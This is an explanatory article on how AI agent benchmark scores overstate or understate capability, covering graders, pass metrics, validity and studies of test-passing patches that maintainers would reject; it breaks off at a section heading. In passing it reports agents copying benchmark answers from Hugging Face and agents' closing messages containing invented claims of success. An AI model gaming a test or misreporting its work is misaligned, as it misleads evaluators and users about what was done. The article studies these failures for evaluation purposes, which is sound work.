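# How Agent Benchmarks Overstate and Understate What AI Agents Can Do

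## What an agent benchmark score is made of

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent has completed each one. The headline score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent passed. Benchmarks exist for software engineering, web browsing, customer service, scientific research and other work. Developers quote the scores when they release models, and buyers, funders and regulators read them as evidence of what the models can do.

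That evidence can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough to put in a benchmark is also precise enough to train for, so an agent may do well on the test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. An agent that does have the ability may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps bots off a website) or a cap on how many requests it can send. One score can contain both errors. The model is only one part of what produces that score.

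### The parts of an evaluation

A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and returns text, so it cannot click a button or run a program. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a scaffold, which consists of prompts, tools and a control loop. The loop shows the model the current situation, carries out the action the model chooses and returns the result. The actions take effect in an environment, which may be a live website or a sealed-off copy of a software project.

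The harness is the software that starts the agent on each task, records the run and grades the result. Its grader decides whether the run passes or fails. The grader may run software tests, compare an answer with a stored one, or use another language model to judge the result. The log is the full record of instructions, model output, tool calls, errors and grading.

The word "harness" has two meanings in the field, which causes some confusion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which runs the test, from an "agent harness", which is another name for the scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, use the word only in the second sense. They paired four general-purpose scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark. A score therefore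 belongs to a model and a scaffold together, and a leaderboard that lists only model names leaves out the scaffold.

A score also depends on the computing resources the agent is given. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups. The top entries on such leaderboards often differ by less than that.

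Every run also needs a budget and a stop condition. The agent may stop when it considers the task finished, or the harness may stop it after a set number of steps, length of time or amount of spending. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, allows six hours per run. It repeats a run if the model provider's service failed before the first call to the model. A run that ends without a file to grade scores zero, so an agent that runs out of time before producing one gets the same score as an agent that submits nonsense.

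### A web task from instruction to score

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. A task might be to find restaurants in a certain town with a certain rating. The browser opens at a given start page, and the prompt forbids Google Search so that the agent must navigate the site itself. The scaffold sends the model the page, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a filter or typing a place name. The scaffold then performs the action and sends back the result. This repeats until the agent stops or reaches the step limit. To save money, Xue and colleagues set the limit at 25 steps for three open-source agents and 50 for Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7.

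At least two people then labelled each run a success or a failure. Because human labelling is slow, Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, an automatic grader that uses a language model in three stages. The model first lists the key points of the instruction, here the town and the rating. It then describes each screenshot, scores the screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, it uses the instruction, the key points, the list of actions and the remaining screenshots to decide whether the run succeeded. The grading prompt is strict, so a run fails if the user wants items under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25. WebJudge leaves out the agent's closing message because those messages tended to contain invented claims.

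The score is the share of runs judged successful. When humans judged the runs, OpenAI's Operator agent scored 61.3% in 2025 and SeeAct, an agent from early 2024, scored 30.7%.

Web benchmarks don't need a judge if their designers control the site. *WebArena* (2023) compares a written answer with a stored one and, for tasks that change something, checks the site's database or the state of the page. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

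### A coding task from instruction to score

The usual format for coding tasks comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). A model receives a bug report or feature request from a real GitHub project, along with the project's code, and has to produce a patch, which is a file of changes to that code. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses the same format with larger tasks.

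One of their examples concerns Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every published book. Its BookWorm component gets book data from Amazon and a service called ISBNdb, and the agent's task is to add Google Books as a fallback. The agent receives a description of the problem and a list of requirements. One is that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several results for a single ISBN. The agent also receives the names and locations of the functions that the tests expect, such as `stage_from_google_books`. Without those names, a good solution could fail just for using different ones.

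The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment that holds the Open Library code from before the real programmers made the change. The scaffold, SWE-agent, gives the model a command line, a file editor, search tools and a submit action. The model has up to 50 turns to read, edit and run code. It can submit when the work appears done or when it gets stuck.

Two groups of tests determine the result. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the programmers' actual solution, so they check for the new feature. The pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. A patch must pass every test in both groups, and a patch that fails one test scores the same as an empty patch.

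A score on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't mean much without the conditions of the run. In Deng and colleagues' main results, from September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting resolved 41.8% of the 731 public tasks. In the same paper, it resolved 25.9% in runs with a spending cap of $2. Deng and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the gap, so it can't all be attributed to the cap. Of the 541 tasks that GPT-5 left unresolved in the capped runs, 394 ended without a submission, and a model acting as judge attributed 380 of those to errors in using tools.

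### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

An agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so evaluators often run each task several times. The pass rate is the share of all runs that pass. Two other measures answer different questions about repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent passes a task with probability q, and its attempts are independent, then

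pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

pass^k = q^k

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, while its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is 0.8^5, or 32.8%. The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or seem to fail two times in three, depending on the metric. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistent results. For example, pass@k suits a programmer who can use good tests to weed out bad drafts, while pass^k suits an airline whose agent issues refunds, because the airline can't simply discard the wrong ones.

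These figures assume that the agent has the same 80% chance on every task. Another agent might always pass the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest. Its pass rate, pass@5 and pass^5 would all be 80%, because extra attempts change nothing. Evaluators therefore have to calculate these measures for each task and then average the results.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates pass^k as the fraction of all possible sets of k runs, chosen from those available, in which every run passed. For an agent with 8 passes in 10 runs and k = 5, that gives 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed pass rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 32.8%, but that method overstates pass^k on average because 0.8 is only an estimate of the true rate.

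### Internal and external validity

None of these measures establishes what the passes are evidence of. Kirgis and colleagues divide the inference from a score into two steps. Internal validity is how well the score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, under the conditions of the test. External validity is how well the result predicts what happens in real use.

Internal validity fails when an agent passes without using the ability the benchmark is meant to test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) examined agent logs and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and taken the answers from there.

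Kirgis and colleagues illustrate the problem of external validity with τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the customer pressed for an exception to company policy. An airline whose real customers push harder than the simulated ones would see a difference between the models that isn't apparent from their scores.

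The same fault can fall under either heading, depending on what the evaluator claims. For example, a token limit, which caps how much text the model may process, might cut an agent off halfway through a simulated cyberattack. If the score is meant to measure the agent's general ability to carry out such attacks, the limit damages internal validity. If it describes only this model with this scaffold and this budget, the score is accurate, but real attackers might not work under the same limit. What counts as a capability is itself disputed.

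### How errors in both directions hide each other

A little algebra shows why a plausible score is weak evidence that the test worked. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent can do, treating ability on each task as a plain yes or no. Let a be the share of tasks it cannot do that it passes anyway, and b the share of tasks it can do that it fails anyway. The score is then

S = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

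Suppose p = 0.60, a = 0.20 and b = 0.30. Out of 100 tasks, the agent can do 60, of which it passes 42 and fails 18. It cannot do the other 40 but passes 8 of them. Its score is 50%, only ten points below the true figure, but 26 of the 100 results are wrong.

Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. An evaluator who corrects only the 8 unearned passes will report 42%, which is further from the true 60% than the original score was. Correcting only the failures gives 68%, which is 8 points too high. Real audits often check for only one kind of error. The protocol in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), for example, has reviewers check the failed runs and change a verdict when the agent had demonstrably done the task but the grader rejected the format of its answer. This correction is reasonable, but it can only raise a score.

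Rankings can also be wrong. A second agent might be able to do only 50% of the tasks and have the same a of 0.20, but a lower b of 0.10, perhaps because its scaffold suits the website better. It would score 55% and rank above the more capable agent.

In practice, a grader's wrong passes and wrong failures partly offset each other in the total score. Human labellers gave SeeAct 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web, and WebJudge, running on OpenAI's o4-mini model, gave it 30.0%. But their verdicts agreed on only 85.3% of the 300 runs, so WebJudge wrongly passed about 21 and wrongly failed about 23. *StructAgent* (2026) reports a similar check on 150 web runs, where the automatic judge wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14, which moved the success rate by only 4.7 points.

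Both comparisons cover only the grader's mistakes. Like the grader, a human labeller will mark a run as a failure if the agent stalls at a CAPTCHA, and will mark a lucky guess as a success if the screen looks right. The a and b in the formula include those cases, so agreement with human labels does not show that either is small.

Estimating them takes several checks, done in order. The evaluator first decides which capability the score should stand for, then compares the test with the real job and looks for signs that developers optimised for the test. Next, the evaluator examines the passes, then the failures caused by web obstacles or the test set-up. The evaluator can then use the logs to correct the score, test the same ability outside the benchmark, and decide what conclusions the corrected score can support.

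## Deciding which capability the score should stand for

Suppose an agent passes 55% of the tasks on a benchmark of restaurant bookings, and someone reports that it "can book a table". This could be a claim about underlying ability, meaning what the model could do if nothing irrelevant got in its way. It could be about configured performance, meaning what the model does with a particular scaffold and budget. Or it could be about performance in use, meaning how often people who use the agent on real restaurant websites end up with a table.

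The same 55% score may be accurate for one of these capabilities and badly wrong for the others. Until the evaluator picks one, nobody can tell whether a run that stopped at a CAPTCHA shows a flaw in the measurement or a limit of the agent.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin explain it with an imaginary man called Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If his examiners test him on Yuan dynasty vases, his successes are evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The examiners can ask whether the test seems a sensible match for the ability, whether its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and whether they differ enough from the results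 of tests of other abilities. They can also check its ecological validity, which is how closely it resembles the conditions of use. A test can do well on these checks for one claim and badly for another, so the examiners need to decide which claim they are making before they check the test.

Some disputes about AI results arise because nobody stated which capability the result was supposed to show. Kapoor and colleagues describe the reaction when Anthropic used Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a computer can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work compressed into days, while critics saw a compiler well short of what a competent engineer would produce. Both could be right, because the enthusiasts were judging whether agents can work productively on a long, well-specified task and the critics were judging whether the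 compiler was production quality. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state which capability they are measuring and what follows from a successful run.

### Who needs each claim

People who want early warning need to know about agents' underlying ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that abilities agents show only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, and that institutions need time to prepare. A regulator assessing whether agents could flood restaurants with fake reservations learns little from a test in which the agent stopped at a login page, because a spammer could log in by hand and let the agent continue.

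Early warning also calls for a different statistic. Benchmarks report average performance, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want best-case performance, meaning what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to get round incidental failures. This can be much higher than the average. An agent that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). The 87% figure is relevant to someone who can run 100 attempts and recognise a success, but a diner who makes one request has only a 2% chance. Readers can't tell from a single published success whether an agent succeeds 2% or 90% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and recommend reporting success per dollar, or pass@k with a large k, beside any best-case result.

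Someone choosing between products needs to know configured performance, because each product comes with its own model, tools and price, and buyers can't get a model with its obstacles removed. A claim about configured performance also needs the fewest assumptions. The evaluator reports the model version, scaffold, budget and results, and another laboratory can repeat the runs. The claim also doesn't require treating every failure as meaningful. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a 2026 paper, defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items with similar conditions. On that definition, one failed item is only an observation, since ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer might have caused it.

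This caution narrows the claim. The capped runs of GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro, described earlier, accurately show what a GPT-5 agent can do with $2 to spend, but they are poor evidence of what it could do with $20.

Before deployment, the score should stand for performance in use. If a third of restaurant sites show a CAPTCHA that the agent can't pass, it can't book tables through those sites, however competent the model might be without the CAPTCHA. Kirgis and colleagues list CAPTCHAs and pop-ups as threats to external validity because they can limit an agent's usefulness even as its other abilities improve. Kapoor and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, list CAPTCHAs among the obstacles unrelated to the capability under test. The two classifications are compatible because the first concerns real use and the second concerns what the model could do. Real settings also contain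 help, such as a diner at the screen who can solve the CAPTCHA, so performance in use may be higher than the benchmark score.

### "It would succeed if it tried"

Underlying ability is the hardest of the three claims to pin down because it concerns something that didn't happen. Philosophers have studied such claims for over a century. Under one long-standing proposal, the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried.

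The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last revised 2025) also distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one she gained through training. In these terms, an agent stuck at a CAPTCHA may have the general ability to book a table but lack the specific one.

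A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Philosophers say the packing masks the glass's disposition to break. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to a chatbot whose content filter blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together can't produce harmful text, but the model alone still can, and the filter masks that ability. A regulator may care about both facts, since someone might remove the filter.

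Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does. Firestone gives two cases with opposite results in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists had them watch puppet shows, which requires no fine movement, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did know something about gravity. In the other case, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language, because chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds. He picked up some words and short phrases but never its syntax.

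An evaluator who removes an obstacle is running the same kind of experiment and may get the same result as Nim. If the agent still books the wrong table after a person has solved the CAPTCHA, then the CAPTCHA was hiding a second failure. A CAPTCHA in the log is therefore not enough reason to credit the agent with a pass.

Harding and Sharadin turn the conditional analysis into a definition for models. They first reject a simpler idea, that a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds. The trouble is coincidence. If a user instructs a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything. Kevin would have the same problem if he had memorised the labels on the vases. (Whether finding such a shortcut is an ability in its own right is a separate matter, which belongs with the examination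 of passes.)

By this definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many test items whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. Background conditions include the prompt and the method for choosing each word of output. The phrase "directed at that task" replaces "trying" and doesn't require the model to have intentions.

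### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test with two conditions. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model that was told to repeat 57 fails the first condition.

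A booking agent could face the same test. Its reservation should move if the request changes from Friday to Saturday, but not if only the wording changes. An agent that always books the first free table will sometimes satisfy the diner, but it won't respond properly to the change of day.

The evaluator then discards the outputs that fail the test, calculates the success rate on the rest, repeats this under several sets of background conditions, and uses the highest rate. Suppose an agent refuses 40 of 100 bookings, attempts the other 60 and completes 54. Its configured performance is 54%, and its success rate when it tries is 90%. The second figure is less reliable when more runs are discarded. If the agent refused 95 bookings and completed the other five, that rate would be 100%, but it would be based on only five attempts.

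An old objection to analyses of this kind is that a person may be unable to try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

Harding and Sharadin see the same problem in a model trained so well that it never attempts to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. They borrow a solution from other philosophers, which is to require that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that amount to that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the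 original proposal, which was about human agents, doesn't explain what makes an action available, a notion close to the ability it is supposed to explain.

Whether an evaluator should set aside a refusal when judging a model's ability therefore depends on what it would take to get the model to try. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a small amount of extra training is enough to produce success, the original model probably had the ability already, and that the amount of computing needed could indicate how deeply it was hidden. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights can do that training, but someone using it through a chat website can't, so the refusal may be a lasting limit on what that person can achieve.

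In practice, the test suits short answers better than long runs. Harding and Sharadin leave open how to test for trying in systems that contain language models as components, which include agents. Two runs of an identical booking request may differ in dozens of clicks. Comparing the final reservations instead would help, but an agent that gives up early leaves no reservation to compare. Even for short answers, Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour can't always settle what an output was directed at.

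Failure after a real attempt doesn't prove that the ability is missing either. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, but she is still able to make putts like it. The definition therefore requires reliability over many items, and an evaluator has to choose how much reliability the claim needs. An airline might want an agent that issues refunds to succeed 99% of the time, while one success in a hundred might be enough to worry a security team.

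### When removing an obstacle becomes doing the work

Any task becomes easy with enough help. A prompt could contain the answer, or a person could fill in the form to book a restaurant table and leave the agent to press the last button. Requiring the model to try to do the task excludes cases where it merely copies an answer from the prompt, but it doesn't settle how much help is too much, because an agent that only presses the last button may well be trying to book the table.

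Millière and Rathkopf (2024) offer a more useful criterion in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. A demand is auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Their example comes from Hu and Frank, who studied whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Hu and Frank asked a model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, and this often gave better results than asking. Tracking grammar and answering questions about grammar are different abilities, so the question format was an auxiliary demand.

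The criterion is less decisive when people disagree about what the ability includes. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or surpass average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. The interpreter removes the counting, but it may also remove some of the reasoning, depending on what reasoning by analogy includes. People can't settle that from further test results alone.

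The philosopher David Lewis's outline of *Nihil Obstat* (2001) defines an obstacle as a "robust preventer", something that stops a person from acting and "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". Lewis was writing about free will, but the idea also helps in interpreting failed runs. A one-minute server outage isn't robust in this sense, so the evaluator can run the task again. If a CAPTCHA appears on every visit, it is robust, and the evaluator has to decide whether it belongs in the test.

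### The case that capability belongs to a system in an environment

Some would reject the search for underlying ability because a model does nothing on its own. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for each possible next token. That function can't book a table, or even write a sentence, until someone adds software to turn text into tokens and choose among the scores. They admit that the line between a model and its surroundings is largely a convention, and suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. If the line is a convention, the argument goes, then so is any claim about what the model itself can do.

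Ordinary language gives this view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jane, who knows how to ride a bike but whose bike has been stolen. Whether it is true that she "can ride her bike" depends on what the speaker wants to know. Another philosopher, Randolph Clarke, objects that a masked ability is not enough. He argues that if something outside my control would stop me whenever I tried to do a thing, then in one ordinary sense I can't do it at all. An agent that meets a CAPTCHA on every site is in that position.

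Token budgets cause a further problem, because there may be no budget large enough to stop limiting the agent. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents whose performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens used, across several orders of magnitude. No single budget on such a curve shows the agent's true ability, so an evaluator can only report the budget alongside the score, or preferably the whole curve.

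The argument also has a statistical version. Suppose success depends on an agent's ability c, minus the difficulty of the task, minus a handicap h that the environment imposes on every task. An agent with c = 5 and h = 2 will then get the same results as one with c = 3 and h = 0, because c − h is 3 in both cases. We can therefore estimate c − h from the scores, but not c or h separately.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) runs into a problem like this when estimating agents' abilities from their results. If the statistical model has a separate adjustable constant for each agent, the results can determine which of an agent's abilities are stronger than others, but not its overall level. Using one constant for all agents largely solved this in tests on synthetic data, where the correlation between true and estimated overall levels rose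 from 0.12 to 0.98. But the shared constant is an assumption, and the estimated levels depend on it.

The best reply is that evaluators don't have to infer the handicap from a single set of scores. They can change it and run the test again. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, defines capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

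A score can stand for the probability that the agent succeeds when the experimenter deliberately puts the task's prerequisites into a chosen state. The result is called "natural" capability when nothing is supplied, "intrinsic" capability when the prerequisites are supplied correctly, and "resilience" when false ones are supplied. If a booking agent passes 55% of tasks unaided and 75% when a person solves the CAPTCHAs, the 20-point difference is a measurement that requires no theory about the agent's total ability.

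Intrinsic capability is free only of the prerequisites that the experimenter declared. The 75% still reflects slow pages, a poor prompt and everything else that nobody changed. The sceptics are right that no score is free of all obstacles, but they would be wrong to conclude that nothing useful can be said about what a model could do. A score is well defined if it comes with a list of the obstacles removed, so anyone who claims that a model has an underlying ability should provide that list.

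The choice of claim also affects how to compare two agents. Giving both the same prompt and tools can hold one back more than the other. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a comparison of ability should use the best conditions for each model. But a buyer who plans to run several models in one existing scaffold has a good reason to test them all in that scaffold.

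### Two questions for any obstacle

An evaluator can decide how to treat most obstacles by asking two questions. Would the task still require the target skill without the obstacle? And will agents face the obstacle in the settings the claim covers?

If removing an obstacle would do the agent's work for it, the evaluator should leave the obstacle in. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether real users will meet the obstacle. If they won't, the evaluator should remove it before testing. If they will, the evaluator needs one score without it, for underlying ability, and another with it, for performance in use. An obstacle that demands a skill the real job never requires makes the task a poor match for the claim. If the score is meant to stand only for performance in a particular set-up, the evaluator can leave every obstacle in place, provided the report describes that set-up.

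If a benchmark measures whether a booking agent can find a table that fits the diner's request and reserve it, a person can solve a CAPTCHA for the agent without doing the work being measured. The agent still has to choose a restaurant, check the time and fill in the form. Whether an estimate of performance in use should include the CAPTCHA depends on the product. If the agent runs in the diner's browser, the diner can solve it. If the agent runs overnight to catch cancellations, nobody is there to help, so the estimate should include it. In a study of how well websites keep bots out, getting past the CAPTCHA is the task being measured, so a person who solved it would be doing the whole task for the agent.

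There are several reasons an agent booking a restaurant table might not have the password it needs. If the evaluator forgot to supply it, the test was unfair, and the evaluator should provide it. If the diner forgot it, the agent may have to request a reset email and follow the link. Resetting a password isn't part of choosing and reserving a table, but it is part of the job for an assistant that people expect to manage their accounts.

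The agent may also have received the password and lost track of it. In a similar case, an agent in Kapoor and colleagues' App Store experiment couldn't find credentials it already had. They counted this as a limitation of the agent but called it a memory-management issue, not a capability gap. That is reasonable if the score should stand for the ability to sign in. But keeping track of credentials is part of completing a days-long task without help, so if that is the target, supplying them again does part of the agent's task for it.

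Whether to keep the confusing date picker in the test depends even more on what the score should measure. Suppose the agent understands that the diner wants Friday but keeps clicking on the wrong month. If the claim is about using websites designed for people, operating the calendar is part of the skill being tested. If the claim is about arranging a meal, the evaluator could provide a tool that accepts a typed date, and the agent would still have to choose the right one. The tool must not also work out which date "the Friday after next" falls on, because that is part of the agent's task. If the claim is about real use, the calendar matters if the agent will book through websites, but not if it will connect directly to a restaurant's booking system.

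Evaluators can also use the two questions to decide whether to raise the token limit in the earlier example of a simulated cyberattack. The limit can threaten internal or external validity, depending on the claim. An evaluator measuring general ability should raise it, because the agent would still do all the hacking itself. The limit should stay in place if the evaluator wants to measure what the agent can do within a fixed budget.

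Evaluators should answer both questions before they see the results. Harding and Sharadin ask them to register in advance how they will test whether a model is trying. Evaluators should also decide in advance which obstacles to excuse, because someone who has already seen the failures can find an excuse for almost any of them. Some cases will still need judgement. For example, Kapoor and colleagues classed a crash in the software running their agent as an infrastructure fault, and said that this was a judgement call. For the booking benchmark, a claim fixed in advance might be that this model, in this scaffold and with $5 per task, can reserve a suitable table when a person supplies the passwords and solves the CAPTCHAs.

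## Checking what was cut from the real job to make the test

Once the evaluator has settled on a claim, the next step is to compare the benchmark with the job the claim is about. The two always differ. Maintaining a software project, for instance, is too large and vague a job for a program to grade, so benchmark designers take out one piece and trim it until a program can grade it. This trimming can be called task shearing. A sheared task is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but its score covers only the part of the job that remains after trimming.

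### One software change, cut by cut

METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, took one of its test tasks from stdlib, a large open-source JavaScript library. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* gives the task in full. stdlib needed a function that returns part of a text without cutting an emoji in half. A family emoji, for example, looks like one character, but a computer may store it as several joined together. The table shows how the full job was reduced to something a program can grade.

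| What goes | The full job | The sheared task |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding context | The developer sets up the project, learns its habits and finds the related code. | The agent starts in a prepared copy of the project, with a link to a related function. |
| Unclear goals | Somebody decides whether the library needs the function and how it should behave. | The instructions give the function's name, its three required inputs and the need to handle emoji. |
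| Other people | A maintainer reviews the code, asks for changes and reviews it again. | The agent submits once and hears nothing back. |
| Irreversible actions | After release, other programs rely on the function, so a mistake is hard to take back. | The code stays in a test copy that nobody uses. |
| Quality standards | The change needs documentation, tests of its own and code in the project's style. | A program runs 26 tests on the function. |

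After the last cut, grading mostly means comparing outputs. One test passes in a flower, a slice of pizza and a pointing finger, and checks that the function returns the second item, the pizza. The agent's version of the function began by checking that each input had the right type, which the human's version didn't do. None of the 26 tests uses an input of the wrong type, so they can't show whether the maintainers would welcome the extra lines or ask the author to delete them.

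Cutting parts of the real job can make a task harder, so it can lower a score as well as raise it. A developer who misreads a request usually finds out in review and tries again, but an agent that misreads it and gets only one submission fails. Some designers simulate the other people involved, such as the customers in τ-Bench Airline, but the score then depends on how the simulated people behave.

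### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Of the things a benchmark removes from the real job, quality standards are the easiest to study, because a person can review work that passed the tests and judge it by the project's standards. METR did this with 18 tasks from stdlib and from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, in a basic scaffold and hid the tests from it. The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points).

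METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the project couldn't merge any of them (accept them into the main code) without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original job took.

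Four submissions are a small sample. If half of all test-passing patches were fit to merge, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable patch about 6% of the time (0.5^4). METR's staff also judged the patches in place of the people who decide what to merge, and both projects have stricter standards than many software jobs.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses a larger sample and real maintainers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for faulty tests. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers the benchmark's set-up realistic because the model receives what a maintainer would see. The grading is not realistic, because it relies on tests alone.

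Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, including 265 that had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from, and mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so part of any rejection rate comes from the reviewers' own judgement. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

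The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, which used human patches for comparison, the gap was 35 points, which would have overstated the agents' shortfall by about 11 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review. Some rejections were about style, but others were more serious because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

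METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution to only one of the problems. On these tasks, the tests were far more likely to pass a bad patch than to fail a good one.

The conditions favoured the agents in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, but disadvantaged them in another, because each agent had one attempt, while a human author can normally respond to a reviewer's comments. METR doesn't conclude that the agents lacked the ability to write acceptable code, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the study does undermine the assumption that an agent that resolves 60% of the benchmark would resolve 60% of real requests without further help. Evaluators can't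 simply subtract 24 points from other scores, because that figure comes from three mature projects, one scaffold and models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Work that comes in bundles

The maintainers reviewed work that had begun as a separate, written request, but a lot of work never takes that form. In an essay on METR's time-horizon research, Epoch AI asked why agents that could handle hour-long test tasks hadn't taken over email, since most emails take far less than an hour to write.

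Models could already write a reasonable email faster than any person. But replying to a message about a possible job requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. Following up on a conversation requires knowing what people said in it, and giving useful feedback on a colleague's work may require expertise in a narrow subject. Giving a model access to a calendar is simple, but giving it access to the conversation would mean recording what people say in person, which raises privacy and security problems and would require social norms to change.

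A benchmark designer can remove all these dependencies by putting the necessary facts into the prompt. The score then fairly measures how well the agent writes from a complete brief. It doesn't cover the work of putting the brief together, which may be harder.

In the same essay, Epoch argues that splitting a job into pieces creates new work. Each piece depends on information from the others, and when the final result is wrong, somebody has to find out which piece was at fault. Epoch therefore calls it absurd to conclude that an agent able to do every one-second task could do any job, just because any job can be split into one-second pieces.

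How much this argument weakens a score depends on what the score is used to claim. A capable human assistant would also write a bad reply without the diary, so such a reply is weak evidence about underlying ability. Missing context matters a great deal for performance in use, where someone has to supply it every time. If the job includes finding the context, as it does for most assistants, an agent that never looks for it fails at part of the job.

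### Benchmarks that put the context back

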